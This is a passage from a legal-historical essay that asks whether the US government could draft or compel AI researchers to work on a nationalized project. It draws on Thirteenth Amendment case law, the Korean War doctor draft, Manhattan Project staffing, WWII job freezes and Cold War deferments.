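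Sibley gave two reasons for keeping Heflin in prison. The narrow one was that Congress could have put him in the army and had let him go to the camp instead as a concession to his conscience. The much broader one was that the amendment does not apply to a lawful call for service "to meet a public need". In a total war, Sibley wrote, Congress could call on men, women and children to do whatever they could. He did not need to go so far to decide the case, so these remarks do not bind later courts, but some have found them useful. In 1978 the First Circuit quoted the public-need passage from *Heflin* in a case about a company that objected to answering questions from the Environmental Protection Agency.

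In peacetime, a draft board assigned Burl Howze, a California farmworker, to two years of civilian work for the Los Angeles County Department of Charities. He reported but refused to work, arguing that the Thirteenth Amendment forbids a civilian labor draft when there is no national emergency. Judge Albert Stephens rejected this argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Howze v. United States* (1959). He wrote that compulsory civilian labor "does not stand alone", because it is the alternative to compulsory military service and helps to preserve discipline and morale in the armed forces.

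That answer let Stephens uphold the conviction without deciding whether Congress could impose civilian labor by itself. In 1970 a federal judge in Louisiana reported in *United States v. Thorn* that nearly every federal appeals court had considered objectors' civilian work and that all of those courts had upheld it. But those rulings covered people who already owed military service. They offer little guidance on a 50-year-old professor who is too old for the draft and so has no military duty for laboratory work to replace.

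In a footnote to *Holmes*, Douglas rejected the distinction between drafted soldiers and conscientious objectors drafted for civilian work. Draft boards usually sent objectors away from their home towns, could send them overseas, and could have them prosecuted for unsatisfactory work. Douglas wanted to show that objectors lost about as much liberty as soldiers, so any limit on drafting soldiers should protect objectors too. A government lawyer could instead argue that because the two kinds of service are so alike, Congress may require either.

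### What a witness owes

Courts can also compel people to testify. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the government had jailed several Mexican citizens who could not post bail, holding them as witnesses against people accused of bringing them into the country illegally. It paid them $1 a day before the trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it owed them $20 a day once the trial began. The Court rejected their claim that the government had taken their time without fair compensation, because a witness has a public duty to testify. According to a footnote quoted in the Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment*, the $1 payment was also not so low as to amount to involuntary servitude.

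Two computer experts tried to avoid giving expert testimony when the government sued IBM for monopolizing the computer market. Felix Kaufman, of an accounting firm, and Frederic Withington, of a consulting firm, had both spent years advising buyers of computers. The government summoned them to describe the industry, the advice they had given and the opinions they had expressed between 1960 and 1972, and offered to pay them as experts. Withington objected that the government was after "the very core of my expertise", which he said belonged to his employer and to the clients he chose to serve.

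In *Kaufman v. Edelstein* (1976), Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit rejected experts' claim to a privilege against testifying. He reasoned that everyone owes the courts their evidence and that expertise was no reason to excuse someone. A privilege for experts would also have to extend to carpenters and tugboat captains. But he started from an earlier ruling that a court cannot make an expert "conduct any examinations or experiments" to prepare for trial. He also pointed out that the federal rules require an expert's consent when a judge appoints them to study a problem.

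The decision therefore separates what an expert already knows from the work she could do next. A researcher who has left a project might have to explain in court why a training run failed, what she advised at the time and which methods she had tried, but no court could use a subpoena to make her rerun the experiment. The distinction is not always clear, because a hard question may require new thought. Friendly accepted that a witness might occasionally have to give a fresh opinion, if she felt able to. She could truthfully answer that she would not know without further tests.

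Friendly worried that courts might force a famous surgeon to spend much of his time testifying instead of operating, and he listed factors a trial judge might weigh before excusing an expert, such as how often others had already called the expert to testify. Judge Murray Gurfein agreed with the result but thought Friendly had gone too far, and he feared that a general duty to appear could make some experts' lives "unbearable". The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure moved partway toward Gurfein's view in 1991. Since then, judges have been able to cancel many subpoenas for the opinions of experts neither side has hired, unless the party seeking the testimony shows a substantial need and pays the expert reasonably.

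### Exceptions without a principle

The duties of soldiers, jurors, road workers and sailors have no obvious feature in common. Jury service and road work are brief, but a drafted soldier may serve for years. Most of these duties benefit the public, though the sailors of the *Arago* worked for a private shipowner. Florida required road work from nearly all men of working age, while the 1917 draft took only some young men. Power, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, calls the exception "amorphous and ill-defined since its inception". She cites the legal scholar Lauren Kares, who complained that the amendment as a whole lacks a coherent body of case law.

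This vagueness has let lower courts use the phrase "civic duty" to approve an odd assortment of chores. Power's examples include cafeteria duty for schoolchildren in Hawaii, community service for high school students in Pennsylvania, housekeeping by patients in an Indiana mental hospital and kitchen work by a man in civil detention. The Ninth Circuit held that a parent who fails to pay child support may go to prison, partly because the state might otherwise have to support the children. The judges in the Hawaii case weighed the burden on the individual against the public need. Power objects that such courts borrow a phrase from *Butler* without doing the historical work that McReynolds did, and she wants them to return to the "time immemorial" test.

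The choice between these approaches could decide a case about compelling AI researchers to work. If judges weigh burdens against public need, the government will argue that national survival depends on AI, and few judges will feel qualified to disagree. If judges ask about custom, the government will have to show a tradition of forcing skilled civilians to work for years, and American law has nothing close to one.

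Power's approach has a weakness, because a lawyer can describe a tradition broadly or narrowly. One of the old English duties in *Butler* was to build fortresses, and a government lawyer might argue that building frontier AI is the modern equivalent. A judge should be slow to accept this, because almost any work with a military use would then count as fortress-building, and the Court's historical exceptions would no longer limit anything.

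### Three ways to draft a researcher

The government's strongest way to obtain a 29-year-old researcher's labor would be to draft her and have the army assign her to a nationalized project. Congress would first have to revive the draft and make women liable to it. The Supreme Court wrote in 1931, in a passage that Douglas quoted in *Holmes*, that the power to raise armies includes the power to say who shall serve "and in what way". Soldiers already write software. Selecting her by occupation would raise further questions, which Congress faced when it drafted doctors.

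A drafted researcher's best argument would be that her induction was a sham. If she kept her old desk, manager and salary, and the project sold its models to the public, induction would change little except to make quitting a crime. In *Bailey*, Hughes judged Alabama's law by its effect and not its label, and she could ask a court to judge her induction the same way. Judges usually defer to the military about how it uses its people, so she would probably lose if the project did real defense work. She would have a better chance if the army lent her to a laboratory that private shareholders still owned, because her forced labor would then enrich a private business, and Harlan's objection to the treatment of the *Arago* sailors would fit her case well.

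If Congress left her a civilian and ordered her to work at the laboratory or go to prison, the government could cite Sibley's remark about total war and McReynolds's "etc." But neither decision required so broad a rule, since the road work took six days a year and the objectors' civilian work replaced military service. Congress debated bills for civilian conscription in the 1940s but never enacted a general one, so the courts never had to rule on it. In peacetime, such an order would probably violate the Thirteenth Amendment. In a declared war for national survival it might not, since judges have rarely blocked the government at such times.

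Congress might try to bring the order within *Howze* by drafting the researcher first and then offering laboratory work as an alternative to the infantry. The arrangement would resemble the one in *Howze* in form, but there the government had a general draft and offered an alternative to conscientious objectors. Here it would be using the threat of infantry service to get a researcher. A court could treat the scheme as a civilian draft because of that purpose, though it might uphold the scheme if it looked only at the form.

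An order to answer questions would be the easiest to defend. A court, a grand jury or a congressional committee could summon her, and if she refused to answer without a legal excuse, such as the right not to incriminate herself, she could be jailed for contempt. But a subpoena has to serve an inquiry, so it does not give the government a general right to have her train its engineers, and she could take a job elsewhere as soon as she had testified. If jhallard is right about tacit knowledge, her answers would also leave out much of what the project needs.

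## The doctor draft and plans to conscript people with special skills

The drafts that the Supreme Court upheld took mostly young men, regardless of occupation. A government short of AI researchers would need a special-skills draft, which selects people by occupation rather than by lottery. Congress has enacted such a draft only for the health professions.

### Doctors up to the age of 50

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the armed forces were badly short of doctors. The ordinary draft brought in few, because most were too old or had deferments, and appeals for volunteers did little better. Congress responded with *Public Law 779* (1950), which President Harry Truman signed on September 9. It let the president order a special registration of men under 50 who were qualified in medicine, dentistry and "allied specialist categories", such as pharmacy and veterinary medicine. The army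 could induct them until they turned 51, while the general draft stopped at 26.

Congress also set an order of priority:

1. Men who had studied at government expense during the Second World War, or whose draft boards had let them study instead of serving, and who had since spent less than 90 days on active duty.
2. Men from the same programs who had served at least 90 days but less than 21 months.
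3. Men with no active service since September 1940.
4. Other veterans, starting with those who had served the fewest months.

Truman's order of October 1950, in the Truman Library's *Prescribing or Amending Portions of the Selective Service Regulations*, required boards to take the youngest in each group first. A board could defer a doctor for his work only if his community needed it and nobody could replace him. Service lasted up to 21 months, a limit Congress soon raised to 24.

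The order of priority made the law easier to defend, because the first men called had received a free education or a wartime deferment and given little service in return. Congress could similarly call first the AI researchers whose doctorates the government had paid for. But many of them never promised anything in exchange, and the people most needed for a project might not be among them.

By October 1952, the law had brought in 3,989 doctors, according to Justice Hugo Black's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953). The government had called about 16,000 doctors, dentists and veterinarians by the end of 1955, and more than 30,000 health workers by 1973, when the draft ended. The draft as a whole took 1,529,539 men during the Korean War, according to the Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics*.

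The army had to induct fewer than 40 of those 16,000 men. Nearly all the others accepted commissions as officers, because the law worked mainly by making induction worse than volunteering. A doctor who waited to be inducted entered as a private and lost the extra pay that military doctors received. Joining the reserves exempted him from the special draft, though the president could still call him up as a reservist. AAI's *Drafting Doctors* explains that under the later Berry Plan, new doctors could also choose to start their service after an internship, after a year of specialist training or after finishing that training.

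### What Orloff won and lost

A psychiatrist named Orloff was one of the few doctors who entered as privates. The government had paid for his basic medical education, so he was in the first priority group. The Air Force made him a captain, then revoked his commission on July 24, 1951, because he would not complete its loyalty forms. The Army inducted him two days later. He applied for another commission but refused to say whether he had ever been a Communist, citing his constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

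The army trained him as a medical laboratory technician, a job he said a layman could learn in four months. He offered to work as a doctor at any rank, but army rules reserved that work for officers. He then petitioned for habeas corpus, a court order releasing someone the government holds unlawfully. He argued that Congress had made him liable to service only because he was a doctor, so the army had to use him as one or discharge him.

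In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1952), the government argued that it could draft doctors and use them for any purpose it saw fit. The Ninth Circuit majority ruled against Orloff on the narrower ground that his laboratory work at least drew on his medical training, so it did not have to decide whether a broader power would be constitutional. Judge Goodman objected that the same reasoning would let the army put a drafted doctor to work cleaning sponges in an operating room.

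At the Supreme Court, the government abandoned its argument and conceded that it had to use drafted doctors within the medical field. It said that Orloff was now treating psychiatric patients. Justice Robert Jackson, who had written the *Pollock* opinion on the right to change employers, accepted the concession. He wrote that drafting people for their expertise and then diverting them to other work would raise questions "not only of bad faith but of unlawful discrimination".

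Orloff still lost. The army would not let him give patients drugs that could induce hypnosis, because he might use them to draw secrets from officers. He wanted the Court to lift this restriction and to order the army to commission or discharge him. Jackson answered that granting commissions was up to the president and that "judges are not given the task of running the Army". A court could review whether the army had inducted a man lawfully, but not whether each of his duties suited his profession. If courts reviewed duties, thousands of soldiers could bring similar complaints. Orloff's lawsuit had already kept him out of the Far East until his term was almost over.

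Three justices dissented. Black pointed out that the law's sponsors had admitted it was discriminatory and had justified it by assuring Congress that drafted doctors would become officers. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that no court could award a commission, but thought Congress might have barred the army from keeping a drafted doctor without one. At least one other doctor who refused to complete a loyalty certificate got out of the army this way, after a court ordered it to release him unless it commissioned him. Another ruling then made the army give him an honorable discharge, according to *Constitutional Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review.

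*Orloff* offers an AI researcher some protection against a pointless assignment but almost none against an objectionable one. If Congress drafted "AI specialists", the army could not make her drive a truck for two years, but it could move her from safety research to targeting software, because both fall within AI. She also could not count on a failed security check to end her service, because the army might keep her on minor unclassified work until her term ended. Congress could protect her better by drafting people for narrower specialties, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made a draft attractive.

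### The doctor who declined a commission

Orloff admitted that the army had inducted him lawfully, so the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the law was valid. William Bertelsen, a doctor drafted at 33, challenged its validity. He had turned down a commission before and after his induction.

In the Fifth Circuit case *Bertelsen v. Cooney* (1954), Bertelsen made several arguments that an AI researcher might repeat. He said that the law's real purpose was to frighten doctors into volunteering, that the services wanted a reserve pool and had no present need for him, and that drafted doctors spent much of their time treating civilian employees and soldiers' families. Judge Strum set these arguments aside as policy questions for Congress. He also rejected the Thirteenth Amendment claim, comparing military service to compulsory road work, but he did not quote any of the limits that the Supreme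 Court had put on such work in *Butler*.

This ruling weakens a researcher's argument that her induction is a sham because the project also serves civilians. Strum did not ask how much of a drafted doctor's work was military. But Bertelsen's patients were connected to the armed forces as employees or relatives, unlike the customers of a commercial chatbot.

Bertelsen also complained that Congress had singled out his profession. Strum replied that the Fifth Amendment has no equal protection clause, so only flagrant inequality would violate it. That reasoning is outdated, because courts now apply equal protection to the federal government much as they do to the states. But they rarely strike down distinctions between occupations, and a shortage of AI researchers would probably be reason enough to treat them differently from accountants.

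### Drafted technicians at Los Alamos

Drafted doctors treated the wounded, so the nearest American precedent for drafted research staff is the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit that supplied technical workers to the Manhattan Project. The detachment had nearly 500 members at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, by the end of 1943 and more than 1,800 by 1945. Many had studied science or engineering, and others were machinists or electricians. Val Fitch, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, worked there as a soldier.

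Congress passed no special law for the detachment. Draft boards called up most of its members under the general wartime draft, and the army then chose them for the detachment because of their training. Some already worked on the project as civilians and stayed on in uniform after their boards called them. Members of the detachment lived in barracks on army pay and worked beside civilians who earned several times as much for similar work.

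General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had planned a military laboratory where the civilian scientists would be in uniform too, as officers. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, agreed at first, but the physicists I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher refused to work under military discipline, which they thought would stifle research. In February 1943, Groves accepted a civilian laboratory for the early stages of the work. Bacher joined, but told Oppenheimer to treat his letter of acceptance as a resignation if the army ever took over, which it never did.

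So the army compelled the junior staff, whom it could select from millions of conscripts, and bargained with the senior physicists it could not replace. Similarly, a draft might supply a nationalized project with able young engineers, but the project's leading researchers would have the bargaining power that Bacher had, unless Congress passed a law that covered them.

### The plans now on the shelf

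The government's power to draft people lapsed in 1973, but most young men must still register with the Selective Service System, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021). The agency also has a plan for drafting health workers if Congress allows it.

Congress ordered that plan in 1987. The proposed rules, published in 1989, cover 57 occupations, from surgeons to people who repair medical equipment, and apply to men and women up to their 45th birthday. Officials could find many of these people through state licensing boards, according to medicaldraft.info, a site run by the draft opponent Edward Hasbrouck. The site also quotes a survey of medical students, published in 2007, about what they would do if the government announced a draft of doctors. In the survey, 8.7% said they would volunteer, about a third said they would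 use legal means to avoid or delay service, and more than a fifth said they would emigrate or refuse induction. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, but AI researchers with money and foreign job offers could follow through more easily than medical students could.

Congress set up a national commission in 2016 and asked it to consider a wider draft of people with medical, language, cyber and scientific skills, whatever their age or sex. The commission voted the idea down. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft*, one member thought it would be harder to win political support for a separate skills draft than for a draft of all young men, and another thought a skills draft unfair. In 2020 the commission recommended keeping draft registration and extending it to women.

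The Selective Service System nonetheless rehearsed a skills draft in January 2026. Responsible Statecraft obtained documents describing one scenario, in which the United States tries to break what resembles a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The war escalates, and after full mobilization the government starts a draft, taking specialists first. The possible first wave includes welders, longshoremen, linguists, cybersecurity specialists, computer network technicians and robotics operators, but not AI researchers. A retired army officer told the magazine that it looked like a list for expanding the navy and running airfields. The exercise shows that planners are willing to select by occupation, though they had in mind people who would keep ships and networks running, not researchers.

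Automatic registration, due to begin on December 18, 2026, would do little to find AI researchers either, because a name and an address do not show who can train a model. Under a law passed in December 2025, the agency is to identify men aged 18 to 25 from other federal databases instead of waiting for them to sign up, which will find more men. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories already register men automatically in some form, for instance when they get a driver's license.

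The start of automatic draft registration is in doubt. The Selective Service sent proposed rules to the White House on March 30, 2026, and withdrew them on July 23, as Hasbrouck reports in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026). He thinks the White House wanted to avoid a fight over the draft during an unpopular war with Iran, but neither the White House nor the agency has explained the withdrawal. As of November 27, the agency had published no details of the program, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from the anti-draft group COMD. Unless Congress postpones the change, the agency may miss the deadline.

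### Officers from Silicon Valley

The army can also recruit technical experts as volunteers. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the army for about 120 hours a year.

All four volunteered, and the army has little reason to keep an executive who wants to leave. But a commission changes a person's legal position far more than a consulting contract. A reserve officer must obey orders on duty and needs the army's consent to resign. People who join the armed forces normally take on an obligation of six to eight years, although the services can release them early. After declaring a national emergency, the president can order reservists to full-time duty for up to 24 months without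 their consent.

The president can also keep people in uniform after their terms end. During a call-up of reservists, a federal statute lets him suspend the rules on retirement and separation for anyone he considers essential to national security. The military calls this stop-loss and used it to keep well over 100,000 people past their expected departure dates between 2001 and 2009. Emiliano Santiago, a sergeant in the Oregon National Guard, was near the end of an eight-year enlistment when the army extended it and sent him to Afghanistan. In *Santiago v. Rumsfeld* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the extension, ruling that the statute applied to him and that his enlistment contract did not promise otherwise.

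A nationalized project that offered its best posts only to reserve officers could therefore stop those volunteers from quitting, a power it would lack over civilian staff. A researcher who accepted such a post could not rely on *Bailey* to leave, because military service is an exception to the Thirteenth Amendment. She would have a better argument if recruiters had told her she could resign whenever she liked, but courts usually enforce the written terms and the underlying statutes.

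### What it would take to draft 2,000 AI researchers

If too few researchers accepted such posts, Congress could try to repeat the doctor draft. It would have to change most of the present system to conscript 2,000 researchers.

| Subject | Present position | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The law authorizes none | Restore the power, for everyone or for AI specialists only |
| Selection | Only health workers have a standby plan based on occupation | Define an AI specialist and allow special calls |
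| Age | The register covers men aged 18 to 25 | Raise the limit to 45 or 50 |
| Sex | Only men must register | Include women |
| Nationality | Most immigrants must register, but people on temporary work visas need not | Extend the duty to visa holders, or do without them |
| Records | The register does not record skills | Order a special registration and require employers to supply names |

The age limit would affect the size of the pool most. Suppose 8,000 people in the United States met the definition, 15% were under 26 and 95% under 45, 80% in each age group were men, and a quarter held temporary visas. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. The present limits would cover about 720 people, far short of 2,000 even if all of them were fit and willing. Raising the age limit to 45 would increase the pool to 4,560, and also including women would bring it to 5,700.

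Congress could thus find 2,000 people without drafting women, but a project would want particular researchers, who may include women. Leaving women out would also be hard to defend in court. The Supreme Court upheld male-only registration in 1981 because women could not then serve in combat. The Pentagon lifted the last combat restrictions in 2015, which weakens that reasoning, and it would be weaker still for a draft that sent nobody into combat. CNAS's *Back to the Drafting Board* (2024) warns that a legal challenge to a male-only draft could delay mobilization.

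Defining the occupation might take the most care. A medical license shows who is a doctor, but nothing comparable identifies an AI researcher. A definition based on job titles would be easy to evade. A definition based on work, such as having spent at least half of the past two years designing or training models above a certain size, would be more reliable, though draft boards would need the companies' records to apply it. Counting past work would also prevent researchers from escaping the draft by changing jobs as soon as the bill appeared.

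Congress would also have to decide how long conscripted researchers should serve. A term of 24 months, like the one doctors served, might cover one or two generations of models, and a longer one would invite more resistance. Drafting them would also be slow. CNAS puts the official timetable at 193 days from when a draft law is signed to when the first inductees are delivered, and the first drafted doctors reached Korea about six months after the war began. A small call for 2,000 people might go faster, but finding them, hearing their appeals and checking their backgrounds would still take months.

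## Job freezes, "work or fight" orders and draft deferments for scientists

The US government has usually steered civilian labor through indirect pressure. In both world wars and for much of the Cold War, it let men avoid military service by doing work it valued, and in the 1940s it also told employers whom they could hire. It ordered only conscientious objectors to do particular civilian jobs, so these methods raised fewer Thirteenth Amendment problems than civilian conscription would have. They might appeal to a government that wanted to keep AI researchers at a nationalized project but doubted that it could lawfully order them to stay.

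### "Work or fight" in 1918

On May 23, 1918, General Enoch Crowder, who ran the draft in the First World War, announced that from July 1 every man of draft age would have to "work or fight". Draft boards would call in men who were idle, or whose jobs Crowder considered useless, and offer them a choice between a more useful job and the army. His list started with gamblers, fortune tellers and race track attendants. It also covered waiters, elevator operators, doormen, servants, sales clerks and most people who worked in sports, according to *From the Dugouts to the Trenches* (University of Nebraska Press, 2017). A man in one of these jobs could no longer rely on a favorable draft number or a family to support to keep him out of the army.

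The order had force because the draft register was so large. According to Geheran's *Selective Service Act*, some 24 million men registered during the war and the army drafted only 2.8 million. Millions therefore had good reason to expect to stay at home, and Crowder could threaten to draft them. But he could not ensure that their new jobs were useful. Some professional baseball players took jobs at shipyards and steel mills, where they spent much of their time playing for the company team.

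Crowder's threat had a sound legal basis because the Supreme Court had upheld the draft that January, but state and local work laws had no such support. Maryland's compulsory work law took effect in August 1917. Mahone (1918), a state official, noted in *Letter to Oliver Hoyem from George A. Mahone* that newspapers had nicknamed it the "Work or Fight Law" before Crowder issued his order. In the South, officials used compulsory labor ordinances to keep Black workers in their old jobs, sometimes at prewar wages, as The New Republic's *"Work or Fight" in the South* (1919) reported. An ordinance that threatened a laborer with jail for leaving a badly paid job had much the same effect as the Alabama statute in *Bailey*.

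### Freezing miners and loggers

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to coordinate the supply of labor. That September it announced a job freeze, which barred employers from hiring workers from listed industries without an official release. Copper mines and logging camps in the West were losing men to other employers, so the commission's chairman, Paul McNutt, declared 12 western states a "critical labor area". Workers there in lumber and in nonferrous metals, such as copper, could not change jobs without permission from the United States Employment Service, a network of public job offices. No law allowed McNutt to jail a miner who left, so he relied on the agencies that bought war supplies, which could refuse to approve a war plant's payroll.

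On December 5, 1942, Roosevelt gave McNutt the power to regulate all hiring in critical areas. A month earlier, Roosevelt had decided not to push for a law that would let the government assign civilians to jobs, because unions and employers both opposed it. The order committed his administration to voluntary methods instead of punishment, according to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter in the Budget Bureau's history of the war.

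In April 1943 Roosevelt issued another executive order, mainly to hold down prices and wages. It let McNutt forbid workers to take better-paid jobs unless the move would help the war effort. The order drew on a 1942 economic stabilization law, which punished willful violations with up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. In principle, those penalties could apply to workers as well as employers. But the order restricted moves to better-paid jobs, and workers who just wanted to quit still could.

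### How a worker got released

Local and regional plans supplied the details. A worker in an essential industry who wanted to move to another employer usually went through these steps:

1. He asked his employer for a certificate of availability, which showed that the employer had released him.
2. If the employer refused, he could ask the Employment Service for a certificate, for example on grounds of hardship.
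3. If he was still dissatisfied, he could appeal to a committee of managers and union representatives.
4. He showed the certificate to the new employer, who had undertaken not to hire him without it. Under the later rules, a worker with no certificate generally had to wait 60 days.

The government aimed its sanctions at employers. Under a plan that began in Buffalo in June 1943, a company that hired men outside approved channels could lose the Employment Service's help in finding workers. A West Coast program announced that September ranked plants by urgency and limited how many people each could employ. In mid-1944 the commission extended similar controls to the rest of the country.

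The controls did little to stop people from leaving. About 6% of manufacturing workers quit in September 1943. In November, officials refused only 2.3% of requests for certificates in the San Francisco Bay area and 8.3% in Los Angeles, and a worker who was refused could get himself fired. According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, the plans probably stopped few workers who really wanted to move. They were more useful for directing people who had already left a job, because the Employment Service could send those workers first to the plants that needed them most.

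Getting people to leave jobs they wanted to keep was harder. In early 1945 the commission lowered the employment limits at less essential plants, hoping their workers would move to more essential ones. Many workers didn't want to give up permanent jobs for temporary ones with unattractive pay or conditions. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, which became a test case, the program broke down entirely.

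These controls were in force when the Supreme Court decided *Pollock* in April 1944. The freezes did not make quitting a crime, so they did not conflict with the ruling itself. But Justice Jackson wanted the right to change employers to protect workers' bargaining power, and the freezes weakened that power.

### The army as a penalty for changing jobs

Draft boards could put more pressure on men than the commission could. On February 1, 1943, the Selective Service System listed "nondeferrable" occupations, mostly in luxury goods and services, and gave men of draft age until April 1 to leave them. Those who stayed could be drafted even if they had children. The agency planned to add more occupations over time. Members of Congress strongly criticized the list, and the agency withdrew it in December.

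Congress also influenced which jobs counted as essential, so occupational deferments, which postpone the draft for people whose jobs the state values, depended partly on which workers had political support there. Congress had told draft boards to defer necessary farm workers, and by September 1943 the boards had deferred about 2.1 million of them, compared with 1.5 million men in all other industries. The deferments covered 47% of the prewar male farm labor force aged 18 to 44, but only 7% of other male workers in that age group.

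In December 1944 Selective Service began using deferments to keep men in their jobs. Under its "job-jumping" rule, a man could lose his occupational deferment if he left his job without his draft board's consent. The War Department agreed to take such men even if they fell below its physical standards. By the end of June 1945, the army had inducted about 45,000 of them. It usually kept them in camp briefly and then offered to return them to their old jobs as members of the enlisted reserve, and few declined.

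That practice came much closer to forced labor than the certificates did. The government could answer that men of draft age owed military service and that a deferment only postponed it. This answer is weak for men the army would normally have rejected, because the army had little use for them as soldiers. They could have argued that the government drafted them to punish them for quitting, and a drafted AI researcher might argue the same.

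### Scientists and engineers in the Cold War

In the opening section of the 1948 draft law, Congress called for "the fullest possible utilization of the Nation's technological, scientific, and other critical manpower resources". Section 6(h) let the president defer people whose work or study the country needed. When the Korean War began, the government had not yet issued specific rules for occupational deferments, and the army was calling up 50,000 men a month, according to Physics Today's *Physicists and Military Mobilization* (1950).

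Under the system that followed, a man could postpone service as a student and then apply for an occupational deferment. The Commerce Department listed essential activities. The Labor Department listed critical occupations, which had to be short of workers, take at least two years to learn and be indispensable to an essential activity. Local boards decided who received deferments, and usually granted them freely when the army needed few men. They also reviewed each deferment periodically, so an engineer who left missile design to sell insurance risked losing his deferment.

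Selective Service called this method "channeling" and explained it in a 1965 memorandum. The pressure began when a young man registered at 18 and continued after he graduated. He could lose his deferment if he didn't use his skill or used it in nonessential work. The agency expected patriotic men to take satisfaction in serving as civilians, and more selfish men to comply out of fear and uncertainty. It called channeling "the American or indirect way" of doing what other countries did by direct orders. It also claimed that many young scientists and engineers would have left defense work if not for their deferments.

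Few students knew of the policy until January 1967, when Henig (1967) published long extracts from the agency's material in a radical student newspaper. His article, *On the Manpower Channelers*, compared the draft's allocation of people to the allocation of scarce materials such as steel under the Defense Production Act. *Spring 1967*, a history of the student movement, credits the article with helping to persuade students to give up their deferments and refuse induction. The exposure thus weakened the policy, because some of the men it was meant to steer now saw a deferment as a form of control.

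The system was also unfair to men who couldn't afford college. A student could extend a temporary deferment through graduate school, a listed occupation and fatherhood until the army no longer wanted men his age, according to the National Advisory Commission on Selective Service's *In Pursuit of Equity* (1967).

The government dismantled the deferment system in stages. In February 1968 General Lewis Hershey, the head of Selective Service, suspended the lists of essential activities and critical occupations and left individual cases to local boards, as The Harvard Crimson's *Hershey Telegram to Draft Boards* shows. Most new graduate students lost their deferments the same year. On April 23, 1970, Nixon (1970) ended new occupational deferments in *Executive Order 11527*. He reasoned that very few 19-year-olds held jobs so critical that nobody could replace them, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon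 Acts In Bid For All-Volunteer Forces*. He could do this without Congress, but he needed its permission to abolish student deferments, which lasted until 1971.

### Did channeling work?

Deferments helped men avoid military service. Card and Lemieux (2000) report in *Going to College to Avoid the Draft* that half of men born between 1945 and 1947 served, but that men with a college degree were only about a third as likely to serve as men without one.

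Card and Lemieux estimated that draft avoidance raised men's college attendance by 4 to 6 percentage points in the late 1960s, and the share of men who completed a degree by at most about 2 points. Much of the extra attendance therefore did not lead to graduation. They compared men's education with that of women of the same age, who faced no draft, and assumed that the ratio between the two would otherwise have followed a smooth trend.

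These figures cover all college students. A man could postpone service by studying history as well as physics, so the estimates don't show how many scientists or engineers the country gained. The evidence on jobs is more limited. A university careers official told Goldhaber, in *Abolishing 'H-A' Jolts 250 Seniors*, that about 660 Harvard seniors were physically eligible for the draft in 1970 and that roughly a third of them had planned on occupational deferments. That suggests graduates planned their careers around the draft, though some would have chosen the same jobs anyway.

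### Limits on using the draft as punishment

In October 1967 Hershey urged draft boards to give priority to drafting men who had abandoned or damaged their draft cards. Boards could already declare a man "delinquent" for breaking the agency's rules, and he could then lose his deferment or be drafted ahead of others. The Supreme Court stopped the boards from using this power to punish protesters.

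James Oestereich, a divinity student, returned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. His draft board in Cheyenne, Wyoming, declared him delinquent and ordered him to report for induction, although Congress had exempted divinity students. Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oestereich v. Selective Service System Local Board No. 11* (1968), called the board's conduct "basically lawless" because Congress had not allowed boards to take away an exemption for unrelated conduct. The Court also let Oestereich sue before induction, even though the draft law seemed to forbid such suits. In 1970 the Court applied the same rule to a music student in *Breen v. Selective Service Local Board No. 16*, because Congress had made undergraduate deferments mandatory.

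David Gutknecht, who had no draft exemption, left his draft papers on the steps of a federal building in Minneapolis with a statement against the war. His draft board declared him delinquent and six days later ordered him to report for induction. He was 20, and the government conceded that he would probably not have been called so early without the delinquency declaration. He refused, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In *Gutknecht v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress had provided criminal trials for men who broke the draft rules and had never authorized boards to punish them with early induction.

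Both decisions interpreted statutes, so Congress could change much of the result. Justice John Marshall Harlan, a grandson of the justice who dissented in the *Arago* case, thought the president might even be able to write narrower rules under the existing law. Those rules could speed up induction for a man who withheld information his draft board needed, as long as he could avoid the penalty by complying.

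If Congress revived the draft and deferred researchers at a nationalized project, these cases would bar a draft board from revoking a researcher's deferment because she had publicly criticized the project, unless Congress authorized such revocations. A law doing so would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The board could still revoke the deferment if she quit, because her job was the reason for it.

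She might also have to wait for a hearing in court. On the day it decided *Oestereich*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Clark v. Gabriel* that a man could not sue before induction when his claim depended on his board's judgment. Claims for occupational deferments usually depend on that judgment. She might therefore have to enter the army and then sue for release, or refuse induction and raise her claim as a defense at a criminal trial.

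### Deferments and freezes for AI researchers

The draft statute still lets the president defer people for important work, but a deferment is worth nothing unless Congress restores inductions.

Even with a draft, most AI researchers would face little risk of being called up. Draft boards seldom called men over 26 during the Vietnam War, and the present limits on age, sex and nationality would exclude most AI specialists. The risk would also be brief, because the lottery would start with 20-year-olds under current plans. After a similar lottery began in 1969, most men faced a serious risk for only a year, and Card and Lemieux found that the draft had little or no effect on the schooling of men born after 1950.

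Congress could put more pressure on AI specialists by making them liable for the draft until age 45 or 50, as it did with doctors, and then deferring those who stayed at the project. But the government would have to be willing to draft those who left, and each induction would take a researcher away from the work it wanted done. Foreign researchers on temporary work visas would not be covered unless Congress included them, though they already face similar pressure from their visas.

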